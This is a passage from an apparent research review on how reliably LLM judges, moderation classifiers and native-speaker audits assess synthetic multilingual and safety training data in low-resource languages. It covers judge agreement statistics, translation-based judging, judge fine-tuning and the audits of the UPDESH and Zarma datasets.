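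The prompts also differed between languages. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where it was tested, but the Cantonese team did not test it, which may have lowered the Cantonese figure.

The annotators also differed. Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese each had only one, who may have been unusually strict or lenient. Four people reviewed the Korean replies, and they disagreed substantially on several of them. Some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. The Kenyan team found that the judge made mistakes in both directions. For example, it did not recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as a refusal.

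Local law can change the right answer too. The Cantonese annotator worked in Canada, where the copyright on a poem in one of the intellectual-property prompts had expired. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry group, advises developers to validate a judge separately for each language and cultural context, and to report how much the human raters disagree.

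The results come from a single run in each language, although the institutes repeated some early tests in English and Japanese and found them consistent enough. Both models that wrote the replies date from 2024. A current judge would probably do better, but the exercise can't show by how much or in which languages.

### Replies that make no sense

A model can look safe because it is incompetent. One Telugu reply to a question about a private person's family drifted into disconnected claims about a village, a film star and the film industry, partly in English. It revealed nothing harmful, but it was not a refusal. The Telugu annotator noted that many replies counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the request. A French reply passed a jailbreaking test because the model had failed to decode the hidden question.

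The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for such cases. Suppose a generator writes 100 replies to risky requests: 50 clear refusals, 30 gibberish and 20 harmful. With only two labels, the judge has to give the gibberish one of them, even though neither fits.

| Gibberish counts as | Apparent safe share | What happens to the gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | It enters the accepted pool |
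| Unsafe | 50% | The filter removes it as if it were harmful |
| A separate category | 50%, with 30% unusable | The filter removes it as unusable |

In the first case, the target model learns to answer risky requests with nonsense. In the second, the pool is clean, but the developer may think the generator needs more safety training when it needs better Telugu. The separate label keeps the nonsense out of the pool and shows the developer that the problem is the generator's Telugu.

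### Judges that agree with people more often

Other tests have found fairly good agreement between automated and human labels. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, March 2026) is a benchmark of 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, which native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 replies. GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, counting gibberish as ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the replies.

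The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Across prompt types, it was highest for requests for harmful instructions (0.71) and lowest for deliberately ambiguous prompts (0.56). The kappa among the annotators was 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

Kappa does not show which mistakes the judge made, though. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 replies for errors and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. They do not say how many of the 400 were unsafe. If GPT-4o flagged the same share of them as it did of the whole collection (18.7%), it flagged about 75, and about 60 of those flags were right. Its sensitivity would then be 60 out of 93, or about 65%, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. This rough estimate suggests that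 about a third of the unsafe replies would have passed.

The replies were also limited to 200 tokens. In some Indian scripts that may be only a few sentences, so a reply that began with a warning could have ended before it reached anything harmful. Longer training examples would give the judge more chances to make this error. Some of the disagreements, however, would not matter to a filter. A polite refusal fitted two of the four labels, because the definition of "safe" included an appropriate refusal.

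Errors by the judge also make the study's best-known result harder to interpret. The models' replies to a prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the models' safety changes with the language. It probably does, but if a model behaved identically in every language and the judge was right 85% of the time, with independent errors, all 12 labels would still match only about 14% of the time ($0.85^{12}$). Real errors are not independent, so this calculation doesn't account for the whole result, but some of the apparent change must come from GPT-4o's errors as the judge.

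In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto had GPT-4o-mini judge an easier question, whether a reply refused the request. Three small open models responded to harmful and harmless requests in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The researchers instructed the judge not to count a warning followed by an answer as a refusal, which directly addresses the main error in the joint exercise. Annotators checked 600 of the judge's verdicts.

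| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| People: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge agreed with people 92.5% of the time, with an overall kappa of 0.79 that ranged from 0.63 in Burmese to 0.93 in Swahili. This is good evidence that a fairly cheap judge can recognise refusals in low-resource languages when it has a clear rule.

In 32 of its 45 mistakes, the judge labelled a reply a refusal when it was not, which is the error that matters most for safety data. If a developer kept every reply that the judge labelled a refusal, 32 of the 146 kept replies, or 22%, would not be refusals. Not all of those would be dangerous, because half of the requests were harmless and garbled replies also counted as non-refusals. The annotators saw a machine translation alongside each original reply, so a translation that made a confused reply clearer could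 have misled them about what it said.

### Harm that a model detects but does not act on

Aziz and colleagues also examined why models fail to refuse harmful requests. The three models refused 87.9% of these requests in well-resourced languages, but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The researchers compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and used the difference to give each new request a harmfulness score. The scores separated the two kinds of request in the low-resource languages, even where the models usually failed to refuse.

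Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, seem to have found the opposite. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that harmful English requests did. Both results can be true. Suppose harmful requests score 10 in English and 1 in Twi, while harmless ones score 0 in both. A cutoff of 5 would miss every harmful Twi request, but a cutoff of 0.5 would catch them all. Aziz and colleagues did find lower scores in low-resource languages, and often needed only one or two labelled examples of each kind to improve the cutoff.

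A judge may therefore have more information about harm in a language than its verdicts show. However, these scores describe the request, and in safety data the developer already knows the request is risky. Neither study tested whether the same method can distinguish a real refusal from a warning followed by instructions.

### Moderation classifiers in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tested five open moderation systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The systems had to identify hateful statements that contained no slurs or insults, and leave alone harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

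Native speakers labelled the same sentences with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) ranging from 70% in French to 99% in English. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

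The table applies the error rates of the two larger guard models to 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are hateful and 900 are harmless.

| Guard model and language | Hateful drafts left | Harmless drafts left | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 9 | 664 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 63 | 642 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin letters | 77 | 721 | 9.7% |
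| PolyGuard, English | 1 | 354 | 0.2% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 16 | 279 | 5.4% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin letters | 40 | 390 | 9.3% |

In English, Qwen3Guard removes most of the hateful drafts but also about a quarter of the good ones. In Arabic, it removes even more of the good drafts and barely improves the pool.

A developer should expect better results than these on ordinary data, because the harmless sentences in the test were deliberately easy to mistake for hate. Sabadin and colleagues also used the guard models to find hate speech, although the models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. All three researchers founded or advise a company that develops harm-detection systems, so they have an interest in finding flaws in existing ones.

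False alarms still matter for safety data, because a good refusal often names the thing it is refusing to help with. A classifier that reacts to vocabulary may reject that refusal and accept a politely worded harmful answer. But looking at false alarms alone can be misleading. The word list had none in the Hindi test only because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script and the test sentences were in Latin letters, so it also missed all the hate.

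A larger model helped little in the languages where detection was weakest. Replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the 8B version raised the average AUROC from 65 to 81 in nine of the languages, but only from 55 to 59 in Arabic. In romanised Hindi it stayed at 54, close to guessing.

None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and many low-resource languages have even less support. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but none of the six that Aziz and colleagues studied. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but Aziz and colleagues left Amharic and Yoruba out of their comparison between it and GPT-4o-mini.

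## Can a judge be made reliable in a language it knows poorly?

A developer with a weak judge can translate the text for it, train it further, ask it narrower questions, or combine its verdicts with those of other judges. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly in languages with far more text than Zarma or Hitu.

### Judging a translation

Models usually judge English best, so the simplest remedy is to translate an answer into English and have the judge evaluate the translation. Unlike a back-translation check, this needs no English original, so it also works on answers that a model wrote directly in Lao or Igbo.

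In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare chatbots' answers in 30 languages. The method works only if the translation preserves the property that the judge measures. To test this for factual content, they translated English answers into ten languages and back, and had a Qwen model rate how much information the original and the back-translation shared. Scores ranged from 0.86 out of 1 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish. Facts seem to survive translation fairly well in these languages, but other properties may not.

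| Defect in the answer | What the judge is likely to see in English |
|---|---|
| A false name or date | The same false name or date |
| Harmful instructions | The instructions, perhaps with a warning lost or softened |
| A wrong verb form | Correct English |
| A phrase copied word for word from English | Natural English |
| An invented word | The translator's best guess |

Translation models are trained to produce fluent text, so when they translate a text into English, they tend to remove the stiffness that the judge was supposed to find. For example, the stiff Estonian greeting "Harald siin" becomes "Harald here", which is good English.

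Suppose a defect stays visible in the translation with probability $v$, and the judge catches a share $s_{\text{en}}$ of the defects it can see in English. Translating first then helps only if

$$v \cdot s_{\text{en}} > s_{\text{direct}}$$

where $s_{\text{direct}}$ is the judge's sensitivity when it reads the original. In Oksanen's test with machinery manuals, 67% or 87% of the planted errors stayed visible, depending on the translator. A judge that caught 90% of the visible ones would have an overall sensitivity of 60% or 78%. For wrong verb forms, $v$ is probably close to zero, so even a perfect English judge would miss nearly all of them.

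Harmful content should survive translation better. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected answers that ten models gave to harmful requests after fetching a web page. GPT-4o labelled each answer as harmful or not, first in the original language and then in an English translation by NLLB, an open translation model. The study dates from October 2026, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

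| Language | Answers | Same label both times | Harmful, original | Harmful, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 95% | 49% | 51% |
| Swahili | 148 | 83% | 51% | 59% |
| Lao | 75 | 83% | 49% | 59% |
| Igbo | 163 | 72% | 47% | 57% |

GPT-4o found more harm in the translations than in the originals in all four languages, though the differences in Lao and Haitian Creole could be chance. It may have missed harm in the originals, but NLLB may also have dropped warnings or made muddled answers clear when translating. Muddled answers were common. In a related test, an automated audit of harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili from the four smallest models classed only 18% as real refusals. Most of the others were unusable or cited the language as the problem.

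The choice of translator also affected the labels. When Microsoft's translator replaced NLLB for a sample of the Igbo answers, GPT-4o gave the two English versions the same label only 73% of the time. Switching translators changed the label about as often as translating the original answers did. Many of these disagreements were probably about borderline answers. Nawal and colleagues counted a score of 3 out of 5 or above as harmful. With a cutoff of 4 instead, the labels on the Igbo and Swahili originals matched those on their NLLB translations about 90% of the time or more.

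A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled fewer of the original answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages. This suggests that GPT-4o was too strict, whereas the translations suggest it was too lenient. Nawal and colleagues had no native speakers label answers in these languages, so we can't tell from their study which is right.

### Training the judge

Fine-tuning a judge means training an existing model further on answers that already have scores. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to create a set of judges called Hercule. For the training data, they used GPT-4o to translate 100,000 graded examples into each of six languages. The Telugu judge, for example, reads a question and answer in Telugu, along with a scoring guide and a good answer (the reference answer) in English. It then explains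 its verdict and gives a score from 1 to 5.

On a test of 500 prompts, Hercule's average kappa with the correct scores was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o without extra training. A version of Hercule without reference answers did worse in every language:

| | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an English reference | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
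| Without a reference | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The reference doesn't have to be in the same language as the answer. Replacing the English references with French ones for the French judge lowered its kappa slightly, to 0.73. But the judge does need to learn from examples that compare across languages. A judge that learned from the English version of the data had a kappa of 0.08 in Hindi, while one that learned from the German version reached 0.70, probably because the English version never pairs an answer with a reference in another language.

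This test may exaggerate the value of a reference. GPT-4o wrote the references and then used them to write the answers that Hercule graded, so good answers were likely to resemble the reference. Native speakers of Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu also rated ordinary answers from three chatbots. The average correlation with their ratings was 0.62 for Hercule, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.57, and GPT-4o did better in Hindi.

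Hercule's scores also tended to be too high. When it made its worst errors on reasoning questions, it often relied on its own knowledge and sometimes ignored the reference. It usually solved these questions in German and French but often got them wrong in low-resource languages, so the reference was least effective in the languages where the judge most needed it.

The English original can serve as the reference for translated alignment data. If the data is instead an answer about a local festival, the developer may have to generate a reference with another model, and if the answer gives the wrong date, that model may have learned the same one.

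Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested whether such training still helps when the judge grades a different kind of text. They translated the same graded examples into Spanish and Basque and used them to train Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. One test resembled the training data, with answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve particular scores. The other used answers that people had scored. The table gives each judge's correlation with the correct scores in Basque.

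| Judge | Familiar kind of test | Unfamiliar kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, before training | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, after training | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, before training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, after training | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The paper gives different values for some of these figures elsewhere, but the direction of each change is the same. On the familiar test, even the small judge scored higher than GPT-5.2 after training. On the unfamiliar test, training made the large judge worse, and GPT-5.2 scored far higher than both judges.

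After each pass through the training data, the large judge gave more answers the top score. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on factuality, logical correctness and harmlessness. A filter with these faults would accept more well-written answers that are false or unsafe.

Both tests measure whether a judge can follow the content of an answer in Basque, not whether it detects bad Basque. In the first test, professional translators had corrected the Basque. In the second, the scores for the Basque answers came from people who had read the English versions.

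In the study, leaving the scoring guide in English raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.73 on the familiar test. Starting with a model that knows the language also helped. Latxa 8B trained on English examples did better in Basque (0.76) than an ordinary Llama of the same size trained on Basque examples (0.72), but few low-resource languages have a model like Latxa.

### Asking smaller questions

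A judge that has to decide whether an answer is "good" must weigh many things at once. Decomposed judging breaks that decision into smaller ones. To check an answer against a source document, for instance, the judge lists the separate claims in the answer and looks for each one in the document:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

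In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) compared decomposition with direct scoring and with ranking answers against each other, using Romanian administrative documents annotated by native speakers. Decomposition worked best for faithfulness, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 96% alignment with the human annotations. Ranking worked best for relevance to the question, at 90%. This difference makes sense because a false claim may sit in a single sentence, while relevance depends on the whole answer and is easier to judge next to an alternative.

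Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reads Romanian much better than any model reads Zarma, and the source document supplied the facts, so we can't assume the 96% holds in a language the judge barely understands. Even in Romanian, smaller models struggled with complex reasoning. The best method may also vary with the judge, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* recommends validating both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language.

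Splitting an answer into claims can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and the developer discards any answer with a rejected claim. If the errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims passes with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, so the filter would discard about a quarter of these answers and a larger share of longer ones. Allowing one rejected claim would keep most of these answers, but would also let through many answers with a single false claim.

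Checking the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. When Gupta and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about Mendel's laws of inheritance, its English answer was 365 words long, while its Hindi answer was only 85 words in translation and omitted much of the content. A short answer like that could score well on faithfulness if its few claims were true. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested whether the Hindi answer supported each claim in the English one. This reverse check requires a good English answer.

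A judge that answers smaller questions may also ignore those answers when it gives its final verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026) asked judges six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe, helpful and carried enough warnings. In several cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the reply safe. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed rule to calculate the final verdict from the smaller answers.

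### Combining languages

One judge can also give several verdicts by reading the same item in several languages. *When Languages Disagree* (June 2026) turns this into a procedure. The judge translates the item into other languages and gives a verdict and a reason in each. With $K$ versions and verdicts $y_1, \ldots, y_K$, the agreement score is the share of language pairs with the same verdict:

$$a = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$$

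If agreement is too low, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and decides again, for up to three rounds. The test used Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers. Half the items paired a question with a wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | One verdict | Vote across languages | Revised verdict | Kappa, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% | 0.40, 0.45 |
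| What a pronoun refers to | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% | 0.22, 0.39 |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% | 0.24, 0.32 |

Simple voting lowered the judge's performance to chance on two of the three tests, presumably because bad verdicts in some languages outvoted good ones in others. Letting the judge compare the reasons behind the verdicts worked better. This method also helped stronger models, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6% on cause and effect. The gains were larger in low- and mid-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

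The kappa values in this study are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on story endings but had a kappa of only 0.29 across languages. If that was its average accuracy across the languages, its verdicts in two languages should match at least 89% of the time, for a kappa near 0.8. The researchers may have calculated kappa in an unusual way, so only whether it rises or falls is informative.

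That direction still shows why a developer should measure accuracy separately from consistency. With five rounds instead of three, consistency kept rising, but accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell, so the judge was increasingly agreeing with itself on wrong answers.

Like translating into English, the procedure can also hide grammatical errors. The judge writes the other versions itself, so it may correct an error without detecting it.

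### Combining judges

Only one of the 33 papers covered in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* combined the verdicts of several judges, and 15 relied on a single family of models.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* measured how well such a panel agrees. GPT-4o mini answered requests in English. Some requests sought advice or decisions on regulated matters such as credit and visas, while others concerned violence, self-harm or crime. Google Translate put the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and six judges then assessed them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini itself. Each cell of the table gives the raw agreement among the six judges, followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

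| Question | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this regulated advice safe? | 74%, −0.04 | 75%, −0.03 | 78%, −0.04 |
| Is this reply about violence or crime safe? | 92%, 0.60 | 90%, 0.48 | 90%, 0.42 |
| Does this reply about violence or crime refuse? | 95%, 0.90 | 97%, 0.93 | 96%, 0.92 |

The judges agreed well on refusals, which have visible signs, but no better than chance on whether advice was safe. This happened in English too, so poor knowledge of the language wasn't the main cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, saying that a model shouldn't give it, and the other judges disagreed.

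A majority vote would have overruled Haiku, but Haiku may have been right. Some of the answers gave a verdict, such as a predicted credit score of 700 to 750, with no disclaimer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the developer's policy, so it can't be settled by a vote.

The study had no human labels, so it could measure only consistency. Even agreement among all six judges would not have shown that their verdicts were right. GPT-4o mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, but it had written that advice itself.

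### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among judges is evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, their votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the formula can never exceed $1/\bar{\rho}$, or about 2.6.

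Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

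None of these three results comes from a test of low-resource languages, where shared training text could well make the correlation higher.

Judges are more likely to make different mistakes if they work from different information. One could read the Igbo answer, another could read its English translation, and a third could compare the answer with a source document or, like the checker in the Zarma project, with grammar rules and glossaries. The correlation in the formula is between the judges' errors, so a developer can't estimate it from the verdicts alone and needs examples that speakers of the language have already labelled.

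## What do native-speaker audits of generated data find?

The most direct way to get labelled examples is a native-speaker audit, in which native speakers read a sample of the data and mark it against a written set of criteria, called a rubric. The historical model is *Quality at a Glance* (2022), in which Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers read samples from 205 collections of web text in many languages. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Even people who barely knew a language could often spot the bad text, because it was in another language or was not language at all. Errors in generated text are seldom so obvious, so auditing it requires fluent readers and a more careful rubric.

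### How an audit works

To audit UPDESH, Chitale and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each of four categories in each of five languages, because a purely random sample would mostly contain the most common kinds of examples. They also kept the mix of short and long answers the same as in the full dataset. A developer who also wants to measure a filter has to sample both the examples it passed and those it rejected.

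The rubric defines what counts as an error and how serious it is. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), raters highlight the faulty words, choose a type of error and call it major or minor. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead a reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact. Reviewers of safety data also need to check whether each request is still as safe or unsafe as it was before translation, and whether each refusal is still a refusal. Reviewers did this for *AfriGuard* (2026), after Grok 3 wrote replies to safe and unsafe requests in English and Google Translate put the requests and replies into African languages.

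A rubric should also separate factual errors from language errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), people rated Icelandic tests for language models and found only 20% of one machine-translated set of science questions acceptable. But the labels didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so readers can't tell from the figure whether the questions need better translation or factual corrections.

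Keita and colleagues recruited five Zarma speakers and gave them a 40-minute training session. All five then reviewed the same 50 drafts separately and met to discuss their differences before starting the main task.

Some examples should go to more than one reader. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), three speakers of each language rated 80 translated documents each, including 30 that all three rated, so they covered 180 different documents per language. Without the overlap they could have covered 240, but nobody would have known whether a low score came from a bad translation or a strict reader.

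Auditors need a rule for settling disagreements between annotators. Keita and colleagues used a majority vote, and if there was no majority, the lead author decided after talking to the annotators. Keeping the separate ratings is also useful, because the final result doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two.

An audit is more useful if the developer uses it to change how they make the data, because correcting the sampled examples does little by itself. If speakers find and correct 50 bad examples in a sample of 500 from a pool of 50,000, about 4,950 bad ones remain. Before Manoj and colleagues generated their pretraining text in Indian languages, they had people rate the output of several models, and then chose models for each language. They used only Llama 3.3 70B to write Odia directly. They chose no model to write Kannada directly, and had a model called Krutrim-2 write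 in English and translate instead.

Correcting a dataset after people have used it can also cause confusion. *SEATauBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, deals with this by freezing the version used in its experiments and putting approved corrections in a separate release.

### What speakers and GPT-4o made of UPDESH

UPDESH has about 9.5 million examples, so Chitale and colleagues relied on their language and repetition filters to check most of them. The filters discarded about 1%. About two-fifths of the discarded examples came from the translation task in which the generator often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese. That task had about 16,400 examples per language and lost about 39,100, so at least 22,700 of the lost examples were in languages other than Assamese. Chitale and colleagues don't explain what went wrong with those, but someone who read a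 few dozen of them could probably have found out.

Fifteen native speakers from an outside agency marked 2,000 examples in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi, scoring each from 0 to 2 on several criteria. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, marked the same examples.

The whole audited sample came from the part of UPDESH that a model wrote directly in each language. The translated part makes up about three-quarters of the dataset, and for that part Chitale and colleagues report only the filters and the back-translation check. The five audited languages also did not include Odia, which had the lowest back-translation scores. If an Odia speaker had read 100 of the translations, the team would have had a much better idea of whether the original translation or the back-translation caused the low scores.

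Nearly all the native speakers' ratings were top marks, and only 27 of about 10,000 were zero. GPT-4o matched the speakers' marks on 96% to 98% of toxicity ratings, but on only 45% to 60% of ratings for fluency and for persona consistency (whether a character in a dialogue stays in character).

GPT-4o's high agreement with the speakers on toxicity is weak evidence that it can detect toxic content, because the speakers flagged only one of the 500 examples as problematic. If they gave every other example the top mark, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them more often than GPT-4o did, and most of GPT-4o's disagreements must have been false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would then be perhaps 2% to 4%, but the share of toxic examples it would catch is unknown. To measure that, the team would have had to add toxic examples, such as 50 written for the purpose by native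 speakers.

The fluency figure is odd in a different way. If the speakers gave 95% of the examples the top mark for fluency and GPT-4o agreed with them 60% of the time, then at least 35% of all the examples got the top mark from the speakers but a lower one from GPT-4o. A filter that kept only the examples GPT-4o marked highest would discard more than a third of the text the speakers rated fully fluent. The judges in Hitu and Igbo made the opposite error and overrated bad text.

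GPT-4o may be poor at judging fluency in these languages, as Chitale and colleagues conclude, but the speakers may also have been too generous. The project paid them by the example, which gave them a reason to choose the top mark quickly and go on to the next one. The usual way to check is to measure how often two speakers agree. Chitale and colleagues report what they call inter-annotator agreement, but they measure it between GPT-4o and people, and give no figure for agreement between people.

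The team may have had few double ratings to report. The rubrics for the four categories seem to have 3, 5, 5 and 6 criteria, so one reader per example and 500 examples per category would give 9,500 ratings, close to the roughly 10,000 collected. Some of the disagreement could also come from the rating scales. Chitale and colleagues say that GPT-4o followed the same protocol as the speakers, but their published sample prompts use a scale of 1 to 5. If they converted those scores to the speakers' scale, the agreement could depend a good deal on how they converted a 4.

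In five of the languages, speakers found few examples they thought unacceptable in the part of the dataset written directly in those languages. This supports a narrower claim than "high data quality".

### The Zarma drafts that nobody reviewed

The InstructLR project used its speakers differently. Instead of reading a sample of everything, they read what an automatic checker had picked out.

For each Zarma draft, the checker retrieved relevant clean sentences, grammar rules and glossary entries and added them to the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then marked the draft as correct or suggested corrections. In one published example, the draft "Demain, a koy Niamey" used the French word for "tomorrow" and lacked the Zarma future marker *ga*. The checker flagged both problems, but one of its three suggested corrections, "Suba, a koy Niamey", still lacked *ga*. The project's guidance on common errors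 lists that same sentence as a tense mistake.

Keita and colleagues tested the checker on 300 sentences, after having DeepSeek V3 put grammatical errors into 200 of them. The checker raised no false alarms on the 100 intact sentences. For 34% of the altered ones, at least one of its suggestions matched the reference correction exactly. They don't report how many of the 200 errors it detected, which a developer would most want to know.

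The checker raised no false alarms on the 100 good test sentences, but it did on real drafts. Of the 2,535 drafts it corrected, 1,978 (78%) had already been right. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at least 4.4%, which assumes that all 42,902 drafts it passed were good. At that rate, it would have had only about a 1% chance of getting through 100 good sentences without a false alarm, so the test sentences were probably easier than the real drafts.

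Keita and colleagues report no review of the accepted Zarma drafts in the main text or appendices, so nobody knows how many of the 42,902 contain missed errors.

Results from the project's other two languages allow a rough guess about the third. Native speakers of Bambara and Fulfulde each read 300 unfiltered drafts. In Bambara, 26% had minor fluency problems and 2% contained stray words, including one in Hindi and one in Russian. In Fulfulde, the figures were 17% and 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts in all three languages on the same topics, and Keita and colleagues describe the errors as comparable.

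In Zarma, the checker led the speakers to 5,120 drafts with real errors, including 557 that needed only small typographic changes. The table shows what that would imply under three assumptions about the total number of errors.

| Share of all Zarma drafts with errors | Faulty drafts missed | Checker's sensitivity | Faulty share of the accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the project's own assumption when estimating costs) | 2,380 | 68% | 6% |
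| 18% (as in Fulfulde) | 3,880 | 57% | 9% |
| 28% (as in Bambara) | 8,880 | 37% | 21% |

The range is only a guide to what the missing measurement might show, because Gemini may write Zarma better or worse than Bambara, and some readers would not count a slightly awkward phrase as an error. The team could easily have taken that measurement by giving the Zarma speakers 300 accepted drafts, as it gave 300 raw ones to the Bambara and Fulfulde speakers.

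It's also unclear what filtering the Bambara and Fulfulde datasets got. The main text says the team applied the full process to both languages, but an appendix says the team left out the checker and the human validation to assess the raw output. If the released Bambara dataset is the raw one, more than a quarter of it probably has a language error.

The speakers improved the drafts they read. One Zarma draft, meaning "A person who is a teacher is there", copied a French construction word for word. A reviewer shortened it to *Alfa fo go no*, "A teacher is there". A checker that looks only for grammar errors could easily miss the copied construction. Five speakers also labelled 351 of the drafts independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, so they seem to have understood the rubric similarly.

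But the rubric covered only language. Reviewers worked in a spreadsheet, where they marked each draft as correct or not and chose a type of error from a menu. The examples Keita and colleagues give from the menu are fluency, suffixes, tense and spelling, none of which covers false answers. The guidelines told reviewers to correct the language and leave the content alone, so a well-written but false answer would pass. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that factual errors from the generator could end up in the finished dataset.

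The spreadsheet also showed reviewers the checker's verdict on each draft. They overruled most of the checker's corrections, but its verdicts could still have influenced them in doubtful cases, as the judge's verdicts may have influenced the annotators in the safety institutes' joint test.

### How far to trust the readers

An audit treats native speakers' ratings as the standard, but those ratings contain errors too, partly because some languages have very few available readers. *AFRICAPTION* (2025) collected 102 ratings of its translated image captions from Yoruba speakers, 38 from Igbo speakers, 37 from Hausa speakers and 2 from Ewe speakers. Ewe had the least support from translation systems of the four, so its captions probably needed checking most.

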